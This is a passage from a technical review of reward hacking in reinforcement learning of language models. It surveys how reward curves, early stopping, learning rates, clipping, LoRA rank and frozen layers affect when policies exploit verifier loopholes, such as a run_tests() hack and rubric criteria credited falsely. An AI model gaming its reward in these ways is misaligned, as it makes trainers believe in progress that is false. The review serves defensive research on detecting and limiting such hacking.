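Moya and colleagues show that the reward curve can say little about when to stop. Their simulation had eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 responses that the verifier rejected. The policy had only four parameters, and the verifier accepted two thirds of the policy's responses at the start. When hacks made up half of those accepted responses, correctness fell from the start of training. When they made up 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when they made up 10%, it rose throughout the recorded run. The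 verifier's reward rose in all three cases.

The initial hack rate isn't enough to predict when correctness will peak either. Moya and colleagues kept it at 30% of accepted responses and varied only the features of the rejected responses. Depending on those features, correctness peaked almost immediately, partway through or not at all within the plotted range. They also prove that, in general, nobody can detect hacks from the training record alone.

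### Checkpoints scored by two sets of judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracks both kinds of score during training. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as facts a good answer should mention. A language model, the training verifier, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

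The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. In each field, they ran training once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 score responses to 300 test prompts using the same rubrics. With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off.

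To see what the policy was learning, they looked at criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, and counted how many of them all three panel members rejected:

| Run | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong verifier | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
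| Science, strong verifier | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, then, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false.

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Stopping the weak-verifier run at step 200 would have avoided the decline and more than half of the training steps, but the model would still have scored lower than the one trained with the strong verifier.

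In all four runs, the training verifier's score was highest at the last checkpoint or the one before it. A developer who selected checkpoints by that score would have missed the earlier peak in both weak runs. Mahmoud and colleagues had only one run per setting, so the exact steps could differ in a repeat. But they also ran the weak medical setting with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of rejected credits rose by about 25 points each time.

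Even the panel's score was unreliable, because the panel used the same rubrics as training. In the strong medical run, judges preferred the final model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the final model's answers were more complete by 1.07 points, but less concise by 2.91 and less factually correct by 0.85. The panel's score peaked near the end of this run, so a developer who relied on it would have kept training. The second measure should therefore differ from the reward in both its criteria and its judge.

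### Stopping signals without an outside judge

Scoring every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. They add the rubric to the policy's prompt, sample ten responses, and then calculate how probable those responses would be for the same policy without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average}\big[\ln\pi(\text{token}\mid\text{prompt})-\ln\pi(\text{token}\mid\text{prompt and rubric})\big].$$

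Δ is zero or negative on average, and −Δ estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's behaviour with and without the rubric. Δ rises towards zero as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them.

In the weak runs, Δ peaked partway through and then flattened or fell, while in the strong runs it kept rising to the end. Within each run, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other, which still allows an error of up to four checkpoints. Δ presumably works because showing the model the rubric produces honest attempts to satisfy it, whereas training also teaches tricks that work only on the verifier. Δ could be misleading if the responses written with the rubric also got worse, but Mahmoud and colleagues checked and found no such decline. Δ can't detect anything the rubric leaves out, and it has no obvious equivalent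 when the reward comes from a program.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a statistical detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training. With Llama2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as judge, this beat both training to the end and training with a KL penalty on the same reward model. The paper attributes the advantage over the KL penalty to the penalty restricting which policies training can reach. But if a penalty mostly acts like early stopping, a different penalty coefficient β might have worked as well, and the detector's advantage may only be that it stopped training at a better time.

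### Stopping before the run_tests hack

In the Leetcode runs of Wong and colleagues, the solve rate rose from about 20% to about 35% by around step 80, just before the hack took hold. A developer who stopped then would keep the whole gain. If the rise was steady, stopping at step 60 to be safe would give up about 4 of those 15 points.

It's harder to estimate how much more the model could have learned after step 80 without the hack. In the experiment with problem orderings by Deng and colleagues, nearly doubling the time before hacking began raised honest accuracy by only 4.7% in relative terms, which would be less than 2 points from a base of 35%. Stopping early may therefore lose little accuracy here, but this is a rough estimate because the orderings also changed when the model saw each problem. In a run that would otherwise keep improving for thousands of steps, stopping at step 80 because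 of a hack would lose far more.

A stopping step from one run doesn't carry over to the next, since hacking starts at different steps even in repeats of the same recipe. If the developer knows the loophole, it's better to count hacks directly. Each step in this environment produces 256 responses, so the initial rate of 0.09% means about one hack attempt every four steps. At a rate of 1%, there would be two or three per step, and the developer would have a warning while most responses were still honest.

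If the developer doesn't know the loophole, the first sign may be a fall in the held-out score, and by then the hack is common. Going back a few checkpoints helps, but the earlier policy may already hack occasionally. Hacking in 2% of responses can lower the solve rate by at most 2 percentage points, which is too little to detect on 300 problems, even though it is over 20 times the original model's hacking rate.

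### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. The rule doesn't require measuring the true reward during training, but the developer must know roughly how wrong the proxy reward is.

The rule comes from geometry. A policy's expected reward is the dot product of the reward vector R and the policy's occupancy measure η. The occupancy measure records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. If there are finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. The proxy reward and the true reward are vectors in the same space. Let θ be the angle between them after removing the parts of each reward that no policy can affect. If θ is zero,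 the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Suppose that training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest:

1. It starts inside the polytope and moves straight in the proxy's direction. As long as θ is below 90°, the true reward rises too.
2. It reaches a face and can't go further in that direction, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward fastest.
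3. At each further face it turns again, and the proxy reward rises more slowly per unit of distance.

Let φ be the angle between the current direction of movement and the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction may be θ further away, so it could be at an angle of φ + θ to the movement. When that sum exceeds 90°, the true reward might be falling. The developer doesn't need to measure φ directly, because the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance is proportional to its cosine. The rule is therefore to stop at the first step where

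$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert R\rVert,$$

where J is the expected proxy reward and R is the proxy reward without the parts that no policy can affect. For θ = 10°, training stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below 17% of its largest possible value. For θ = 30° the threshold is 50%, and for θ = 60° it is 87%.

Because the rule protects against the worst case, it can stop training while the true reward is still rising. Suppose θ is 30° and the path has turned 70° away from the proxy, so the rule stops training. If the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, it is 100° from the path and falling. If it lies on the near side, it is only 40° from the path and rising at 77% of its fastest possible rate.

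Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. Without the rule, the true reward ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. With the correct θ, the rule prevented every such fall but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It gave up less when θ was smaller. Because most experiments had no fall to prevent, the researchers recommend the rule mainly where avoiding one is essential.

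If the developer sets θ too high, training stops sooner than necessary but stays safe, while setting it too low can be as bad as not stopping early at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the amount of data used to train the reward model.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a correct answer, a hack and a failure. A verifier scores them 1, 1 and 0, while their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, so the angle between the two rewards is 60°. The rule would let training turn failures into any mixture of correct answers and hacks. It would stop training once hacks began to replace correct answers, but also if correct answers began to replace hacks, because the verifier gives both the same score.

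With more possible responses, the angle θ depends on how many of them are hacks. If rejected responses vastly outnumber the rest, θ is 45° with one possible hack per correct answer and 72° with nine. Nobody can count the possible hacks for a programming problem. The occupancy measure is also hard to compute in large environments, and estimating it from samples may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. The rule is more useful for understanding why the proxy's slope matters than for deciding when to stop training a language model.

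### What clipping limits

PPO's clipping limits how much the policy changes from one batch to the next, but it doesn't limit the total change from the reference policy, so small changes can add up to a large one. Smaller steps might still make it easier to stop early, since the policy changes less between checkpoints.

If clipping limited the rise in each token's probability to a relative 20% per batch, a token that starts a hack would need at least 38 batches to go from 0.09% to 79%, while a correct answer that starts at 20% would need at least eight to reach the same level. Clipping can thus slow rare behaviour more than common behaviour, which gives some protection early in training. But the Leetcode hack took 80 to 100 steps to take hold, so a 38-batch minimum would not have ruled it out.

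Clipping often has no effect. Before the first update on a fresh batch, the current policy is identical to the policy that wrote the batch, so the ratio ρ equals 1 for every token. Clipping matters only when the developer makes several updates from the same batch, or when the batch comes from an older policy. Wong and colleagues trained on-policy, which normally means one update per batch, so clipping probably never had any effect in their runs. Even when clipping does have an effect, a token's probability can rise by more than the 20% limit. Clipping removes the incentive to raise that token's probability further, but updates for other tokens change the same weights and can push it past the limit.

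### When a smaller learning rate only takes longer

The learning rate scales every update, whether or not clipping applies. If the steps are small enough, training roughly follows a smooth path called the gradient flow. After k steps at learning rate η, the policy is near the point on that path at time kη. Halving the rate and doubling the number of steps therefore leads to roughly the same policy.

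Moya and colleagues checked this in a simulation where hacks initially made up half of the accepted responses. They used five learning rates from 0.025 to 0.4 and compared each run with the exact flow at matching times. The slowest run needed 2,000 steps to cover the same path that the fastest covered in 125. Even at a rate of 0.4, the largest gaps in the probabilities of acceptance and correctness and in the hacked share were only on the order of 0.01, and they shrank at lower rates. The smaller rates delayed the hacking but did not prevent any of it.

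Random sampling doesn't change this on average. At 256 responses per step and a hack rate of 0.09%, the Leetcode policy would attempt the hack about 18 times in 80 steps, even if the rate stayed at its initial level. At half the learning rate, the policy would need 160 steps to cover the same path and would make about 37 attempts, each with half the effect. The total effect would be about the same but would depend less on chance.

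Comparing runs after a fixed number of steps is therefore misleading. Suppose a developer halves the learning rate, trains for 200 steps as before and finds less hacking. The original run may have shown just as little hacking at step 100.

### When the learning rate changes the outcome

Larger steps can take the policy off the smooth path, so training may end with a different policy. This matters most when the verifier accepts both a correct answer and a wrong one, because the reward doesn't determine how often the final policy gives each.

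Li and colleagues found large differences of this kind in their multiplication environment. They trained for 400 steps with Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. The table shows how much the share of errors among accepted responses changed from its starting value of about 0.13, averaged over ten seeds:

| Learning rate | Wrong answer accepted on one prompt | Wrong answer accepted on all 64 | Final verifier reward, all 64 |
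|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 1.000 |
| 0.03 | +0.331 | +0.651 | 0.319 |

When each prompt had its own accepted error, training suppressed it in all ten seeds at the three smallest rates and amplified it in all ten at the two largest. When all prompts accepted the same error, raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.003 was enough to make it dominate. At 0.001 the average was +0.028, but final shares varied widely, from 0.02 to 0.56.

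The four smallest learning rates all reached a verifier reward of at least 0.997 in the last column, leaving almost nothing to gain, but ended with very different shares of errors. At 0.03, training diverged. The smaller rates therefore hadn't simply made less progress along the same path, though more steps might still have changed the slower runs a little.

### Updates shared across prompts

Part of the explanation is that all prompts use the same weights, so each prompt's updates affect the others. Let V be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, assumed equal on every prompt, and u the share of prompts on which it accepts one particular wrong answer. Where the verifier accepts that answer, its advantage is 1 − V, and where it rejects it, −V. If every prompt influences the others equally and the wrong answer is equally likely on all of them, the net push on it is proportional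 to

$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V.$$

In this environment V starts at about 0.475. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts on one prompt in 64 has u = 0.016, so updates from the other prompts make it less likely. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts on every prompt has u = 1, so updates make it more likely until V reaches 1. Correct answers gain much less from updates on other prompts, since learning that 6 × 7 is 42 does little for 3 × 5. Li and colleagues measured how well the updates from different prompts align, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. The average was 0.29 for the wrong answer accepted on every prompt and 0.03 for correct answers.

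The formula implies that stopping early could leave an error near its peak. With u = 0.6, the push is upward until V passes 0.6 and downward after that, so the error would become more common early in training and rarer later. Li and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can be amplified early and suppressed later, but they caution that the formula covers only one influence on the error, and others are about as large.

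Sharing parameters between prompts explains only part of the learning rate's effect. When each prompt had its own parameters, the share of errors still rose by about 0.11 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 0.16 at 0.03, regardless of how many prompts accepted the same error. Under Adam, a wrong answer that starts out less likely than the correct one can overtake it. A large step presumably makes this easier, and once the policy earns full reward on a prompt, the reward doesn't push it back toward the correct answer.

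### Choosing a learning rate

A small learning rate that works with one training method may fail with another. With plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the smallest of three rates still raised the universal error by 0.867, and accuracy fell to zero. With Adam at a rate of 0.001, the error rose by 0.028 using exact gradients but by 0.623 using GRPO, which estimates gradients from eight responses per prompt. With GRPO at 0.0003, the error fell by 0.032.

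The developer also has to choose the learning rate without seeing the true reward. Li and colleagues choose the smallest rate whose final verifier reward is within 0.001 of the best. With exact gradients, this rule selects a learning rate of 0.001 and avoids most of the damage. With GRPO the rule fails, because the verifier reward was 0.996 at the smallest rate and 1.000 at the largest. The difference rules out the smallest rate, even though the largest raised the share of errors by 0.869. A tolerance of 0.005 would have led to the safer choice. A developer who tunes the learning rate to gain the last fraction of a percent of proxy reward may therefore be selecting for hacking.

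All of these results come from the tiny multiplication model. For language models, the closest evidence is the finding by Deng and colleagues that the learning rate affects when hacking takes over. Their simulator scales each update in proportion to the learning rate, which in effect assumes that a smaller rate slows down the same process. It predicted the shift in onset reasonably well. That fits the view that a smaller rate mostly delays hacking, but the time of onset doesn't measure how much honest learning came before it, and that amount could differ between runs.

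No published experiment seems to have tested whether the learning rate affects reward hacking in a full-size language model. Such a test would involve training models at several rates, with proportionally more steps at the smaller ones, and comparing their hack rates at equal true reward.

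## Low-rank adapters and frozen layers

A developer can also restrict how the weights can change, usually by training a low-rank adapter (LoRA) or freezing some of the layers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls LoRA inherently more stable than full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, because the low rank limits how far the policy can drift. In the Leetcode experiment, Wong and colleagues trained a rank-32 adapter and the model still hacked in all ten repeated runs, so any such limit was too loose to prevent hacking. But LoRA might reduce or delay hacking compared with full fine-tuning.

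### What the rank limits

The correction BA that LoRA adds to a fixed matrix W usually comes with a scaling factor α, so the layer computes with

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here r is the rank. B normally starts at zero, so the policy is initially identical to the reference policy. At rank 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix gets 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 trainable numbers, a quarter as many as at rank 32.

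*LoRA-Pro* (2024) shows that a LoRA step has the same effect as a full fine-tuning step whose gradient has rank at most 2r, where r is the adapter's rank. But the rank doesn't limit how far the weight matrix can move, since a rank-1 matrix can be as large as any other.

Two runs at the same rank can move the policy by very different amounts, because other settings also affect the distance. One is the scaling factor α. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used rank 8 with α = 64, which multiplies BA by 8. With α = 1, the multiplier was 1/8 and the trained model's win rate was about 6 points lower. The distance also depends on the learning rate, which affects how fast A and B grow, and on which matrices the developer gives an adapter.

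A developer who trains with LoRA can directly measure how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy. Switching the adapter off restores the reference policy, so measuring KL divergence takes extra computation but no second copy of the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that saves 140 GB of memory, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

### The claim that LoRA can replace a KL penalty

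Sun and colleagues suggested early on that LoRA itself keeps a policy close to its starting point. They used PPO to train LLaMA 7B, an open language model, to follow instructions, with adapters only in the attention layers. A pool of language models then compared the trained model's responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

Before reinforcement learning, LLaMA won 37.0% of the comparisons. Afterwards it won 46.7% with the standard KL penalty and 48.2% without it, averaged over three runs each. A publicly released version that another team trained with full fine-tuning and a penalty also won 46.7%. Since removing the penalty did not lower the win rate, Sun and colleagues conjectured that LoRA was limiting how much the policy changed in the penalty's place, because most of the weights stayed fixed.

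Their KL measurements don't fit this explanation well. By step 180, the divergence without a penalty was about six times as high as with the standard one, so LoRA alone had not kept the policy as close to its starting point as the penalty did. Even at a LoRA rank of only 8, the policy was overoptimized: win rates were highest at roughly 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token and fell beyond that, while the reward model's score kept rising up to about 0.16. Over a 200-token response, 0.12 nats per token adds up to 24 nats, compared with only about 5 needed for the Leetcode hack.

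The results on factual accuracy favour LoRA more. Sun and colleagues asked the models for biographies of 183 people and measured the share of claims that were correct:

| Model | Correct claims | Claims per biography | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 19.3 | 121 |
| Full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 34.5% | 37.1 | 248 |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 39.4% | 26.7 | 171 |
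| LoRA, no penalty | 38.4% | 33.9 | 218 |

PPO made the biographies longer and less accurate, but accuracy fell less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Length can't explain all of the difference, because the LoRA model trained without a KL penalty wrote almost as many claims as the fully fine-tuned one. However, the fully fine-tuned model came from a different training run with fewer steps. Sun and colleagues had two GPUs and would have needed eight to do full fine-tuning themselves. They call the lack of a full fine-tuning run without a KL penalty a major caveat.

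### A bound that depends on rank

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, made that comparison. They also derived an upper bound on the KL divergence that an adapter can cause:

$$\mathrm{KL}\ \le\ \mu e^{\mu},\qquad \mu=\sqrt{rk}\,\big(\lVert B_0\rVert\,\lVert\Delta A\rVert+\lVert A_0\rVert\,\lVert\Delta B\rVert\big),$$

up to terms that are negligible when the learning rate is small. Here k is the width of the layer's input, A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's starting values, and ΔA and ΔB are the changes during training. The double bars mean the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If the norms stay the same, a lower rank gives a lower bound.

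The theorem assumes a single layer with yes-or-no outputs, plain gradient descent and a small change in the policy. A real language model has dozens of layers, and later layers can amplify a small change in an earlier one. Language models are also normally trained with Adam or a similar optimizer. Rottman and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and offer the theorem only as qualitative intuition.

It is weak even as intuition, because the factor √r comes from a loose step in the proof. That step allows the adapter's change to stretch an input by up to √r times the change's spectral norm. By definition, a matrix can't stretch any input by more than its spectral norm, so the same proof works without √r.

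Rottman and colleagues also give a version of the bound that uses the run's settings instead of the norms. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, gradients no larger than 1, and the learning rate and number of steps from their experiments, the exponent is about 1,800 at rank 4 and 2,400 at rank 128. The bound is therefore at least about e^1,800 nats, which is too large to rule anything out.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

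Rottman and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B with GRPO for 300 steps on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They tried six adapter ranks from 4 to 128, each both without a KL penalty and with one at β = 0.05 (using the k₃ estimator in the loss, as is usual for GRPO).

KL divergence rose with rank in all three models and was roughly ten times as high at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. Removing the penalty changed GSM8K accuracy very little, with average differences of −0.04 points for Qwen, +0.2 for Llama and +1.5 for Gemma.

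They then trained Gemma with either a rank-16 adapter or full fine-tuning, each with and without the penalty. The two adapter runs had about a tenth of the KL divergence of the corresponding full fine-tuning runs, while the penalty lowered the divergence only modestly. The final reward was just below 4 in both adapter runs, 3 in the full fine-tuning run with the penalty, and 0 in the one without it.

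This is the most direct evidence that LoRA limits drift. The adapter reached a higher reward than full fine-tuning with less KL divergence, so it did not drift less simply because it had learned less. But each setup was run with only one random seed, and chance can affect both the final reward and whether a run collapses. The four runs also appear to share one learning rate, although full fine-tuning usually needs a smaller one than LoRA. The full fine-tuning runs may have drifted further and collapsed because their steps were too large.

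Other results suggest that the learning rate matters. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3 8B with full fine-tuning, no KL penalty and a learning rate that fell gradually during training. All three runs ended with an accuracy between 64% and 78%. With a constant learning rate, every method they tried collapsed immediately, including LoRA.

The comparison between ranks also doesn't separate drift from learning. Without a penalty, Gemma's GSM8K accuracy rose with every increase in rank, from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128, so the lower-rank adapters may have stayed closer to the reference policy partly because they learned less. In addition, if a developer raises α in proportion to the rank, as many do, each step changes the layer's output more at a higher rank. Some of the extra KL divergence might then disappear with a smaller learning rate.

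Neither Sun and colleagues nor Rottman and colleagues trained on a reward with a known loophole, so neither measured a hack rate. In the Gemma run that collapsed, even the proxy reward fell to zero. LoRA may have prevented a breakdown in training there, but that doesn't show it would keep the policy from exploiting a flaw in the reward.

### Less drift or less learning

Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, had a similar difficulty in telling the two apart. They trained five small models with GRPO for up to about 300 steps and measured how much the policy's entropy, or the variety of its choices, changed:

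| Rank | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | DeepScaleR 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −13.7% | −5.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | +37.7% |
| 64 | −67.9% | −62.1% | −2.7% | −11.0% | −3.8% |
| 256 | −92.5% | −60.1% | −27.0% | −61.5% | −31.7% |

Higher ranks mostly produced larger changes, and Khan and colleagues conclude that a low rank keeps the policy close to its starting point. But the rank-8 adapters consistently learned little. The clearest improvement came at rank 256, where DeepScaleR's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. Two other models, Qwen2.5 Math and Qwen3, got worse at rank 256 and were mostly unchanged at lower ranks.

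Entropy is also an imperfect measure of drift. If a policy always gives one answer and then learns to always give another, it has changed a lot, but its entropy is the same. Like Rottman and colleagues, Khan and colleagues ran one seed per setting, and they kept α and the learning rate fixed.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) comes closer to reward hacking. It compares a rank-32 adapter with full fine-tuning on tasks where language models grade the responses against rubrics. The scores are averages over 1,000 test prompts:

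| Reward during training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| First single judge | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| Second single judge | 0.317 | 0.295 |
| Several judges combined | 0.330 | 0.295 |

LoRA's responses were also two to four times shorter on average, which the paper describes as useful when a policy tends to exploit length. That could be a benefit, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that training on rubrics made answers less concise. But better judges improved the results only with full fine-tuning, and the paper suggests that the adapter had too little capacity to benefit from them at this training budget. The shorter responses could therefore just mean that LoRA had made less progress. The paper doesn't compare LoRA with an earlier checkpoint from full fine-tuning, which might have had the same score and equally short answers.

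LoRA doesn't reliably prevent policies from exploiting length either. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) trained its policies with LoRA adapters and a KL penalty weight of 0.04, but on one of its datasets, responses still tended to become endlessly long after PPO.

Tuning hyperparameters for reward can weaken whatever protection a low rank gives. *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searched over LoRA settings, learning rates and batch sizes and kept the model with the highest average reward. If the reward has a flaw, selecting this way favours the settings that exploit it best.

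Lowering the rank can even reduce true reward without affecting the proxy. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) tested adapters with rank 20 instead of 32 in the layers with the smallest gradients. Under GRPO, training reward was the same as with rank 32, but accuracy on the evaluation problems fell. The paper's tentative explanation is that these layers handle tasks such as output formatting and numerical precision, which the original model already did well.

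The direction of the updates may matter more than how many directions are available. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* reports that the main directions of weight change were less consistent during training in a run that learned to hack than in a clean run. This was true for both the strongest direction alone and the five strongest. A rank limit treats all directions alike, so it can't favour the ones a clean run would take.

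### Why a high rank can stop training from working

If higher ranks allow more drift, a very high rank might seem to invite hacking. Kazakov and Javat found a different problem. They trained Qwen3 8B on hard mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty, once at each of eight ranks:

| Rank | Accuracy | Effective rank of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 79.3% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 78.1% | 4.7 |
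| 16 | 76.2% | 7.1 |
| 32 | 77.3% | 10.2 |
| 64 | 73.1% | 13.8 |
| 128 | 4.7% | 9.7 |
| 256 | 2.3% | 18.0 |

Accuracy was between 73% and 79% at ranks up to 64 and near zero at higher ranks. This failure differs from reward hacking because the higher-rank policies rarely gave an answer that the verifier accepted. In another set of runs with larger batches, Kazakov and Javat found that accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero throughout training at the ranks that failed.

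A developer can see such a collapse on an ordinary plot of the verifier's accuracy, whereas hacking looks like success there. Lowering the rank may fix a collapse, but that is no evidence that it would reduce hacking. (The reward did include a bonus of up to 0.75 for correct formatting, compared with 1 for a correct answer. A policy could earn the bonus with wrong answers, so low accuracy doesn't exclude every kind of hack.)

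Rank alone didn't determine where training failed. When Kazakov and Javat doubled the batch size, which halved the number of steps, rank 64 fell to about 9% in both seeds they tried. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab had earlier used the same base model at rank 128 without collapse. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combination of rank, batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule. They also kept α at 32, so the multiplier α/r fell from 32 at rank 1 to 0.125 at rank 256, and they didn't tune the learning rate for each rank. DoRA, a LoRA variant that handles the size and direction of the weights separately, still reached 75% at rank 64, after declining gradually from 84% at rank 16.

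The last column of the table shows the effective rank, which measures how many directions an update uses, giving more weight to those with larger changes. At a rank limit of 64, the effective rank was only about 14. A rank limit well above what training would use anyway probably does little to reduce how far the policy drifts.

The rank 1 result in the table raises a harder problem for LoRA as a safeguard. Rank 1 did as well as any other rank, and slightly better than full fine-tuning, which reached 77.3% with the same seed. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) disputes that the smallest ranks are enough for the best performance, so this may not hold in other settings. Where it does hold, even a rank 1 adapter has enough capacity to learn everything the policy would otherwise learn from training, and it may have enough to learn a hack as well.

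### Frozen layers

Freezing layers is a simpler way to limit changes to the weights, but developers have often done it for reasons unrelated to drift. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue agent that DeepMind built on its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. DeepMind froze all but the last 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers.

The team froze the layers to save memory. Reinforcement learning needed five models at once, including the policy, the reference policy and the reward models, and all of them could share the 64 frozen layers. The team used a KL penalty to keep the policy from collapsing into a single high-reward response. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), which describes DeepMind's earlier GopherCite, gives the same reason for its KL penalty.

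The sixteen layers of Chinchilla left trainable contain about 14 billion weights, more than three times as many as all of Qwen3-4B, the model that learned the Leetcode hack. Freezing four fifths of a large model therefore restricts the policy far less than a typical adapter does, at least by parameter count.

When DeepMind trained Sparrow only on a reward model for people's preferences, people preferred its responses much more often. It also broke the rules for good behaviour more often, despite the frozen layers and the penalty. Violations fell when DeepMind added a second reward model for the rules and trained on conversations meant to provoke rule-breaking. DeepMind did not vary the number of frozen layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether freezing affected the violations.

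Experiments that vary the frozen layers are rare, and none seems to have measured reward hacking in a language model. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) trained a model that handles images and text with GRPO for 2,000 steps, freezing a different group of layers in each run. Freezing the late layers removed the benchmark gains. If that also holds for text, freezing the late layers would block useful learning, and freezing only the early ones, as in Sparrow, would still let the most important layers change.

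*Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared freezing 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the layers. Under GRPO, freezing at least half gave the best results, but the error on each test set changed by at most 0.003, and errors ranged from about 0.11 to 0.20 across test sets. The models predicted time series and had no known loophole to exploit, so the result is weak evidence about whether freezing layers would stop a language model from reward hacking.

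Freezing every original weight doesn't necessarily limit how much reward a model gains either. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) froze an entire image generator and used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors, which are added to the model's activations. On the test sets, the steered model gained more reward than two versions trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and people liked its images about as much as those from the other two.

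## How small an update a hack needs

Limiting an adapter's rank is a good safeguard only if the exploit needs a larger update than the task does. A developer could then lower the rank until the hacking stopped and still keep most of what training was meant to teach. Few experiments have directly tested whether exploits need larger updates, but most of the evidence suggests they don't.

### About one bit per response

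Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman wrote with the company in September 2025, estimates how much a model can learn from rewards. In supervised training, every token of an example is something to learn from, so the information grows with the length of the text. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote the text itself, and the only news is the response's advantage, which is worth roughly one bit however long the response is. One of the experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, so the rewards carried at most about

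$$10{,}000\times 32\times 1\ \text{bit}=320{,}000\ \text{bits}.$$

A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number.

The experiments matched the estimate. Schulman and his colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of mathematics problems, trying a range of learning rates for each rank, and found that rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise. They also trained Qwen3 8B on a larger and harder set, where adapters of different ranks learned at nearly the same pace as full fine-tuning. In supervised training, lower-rank adapters fell behind once the data exceeded what they could store. So rank limits what an adapter can learn, but these reinforcement learning runs didn't come close to the limit.

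The same count covers everything a policy learns from its rewards, including a hack. In the Leetcode environment, the reward takes one of three values, so each reward carries at most 1.6 bits. By step 100, when the run_tests() hack had taken hold, the model had received 25,600 rewards, so everything it had learned from them about both programming and the loophole came from at most about 41,000 bits.

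This argument is only about storage. An adapter with plenty of room may still be unable to represent a particular behaviour, or training may fail to find it.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below rank 1. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes almost everything in advance:

1. Find the two strongest singular directions of each weight matrix W (the directions in which it stretches its input most) and store them as fixed matrices U, Σ and V.
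2. Draw a few small random matrices P₁, P₂ and so on, and fix those too.
3. Train only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on that mix the random matrices, and share them between layers.

The layer then computes with

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

Thirteen trained numbers can change every weight in these matrices, but only along 13 directions fixed before training.

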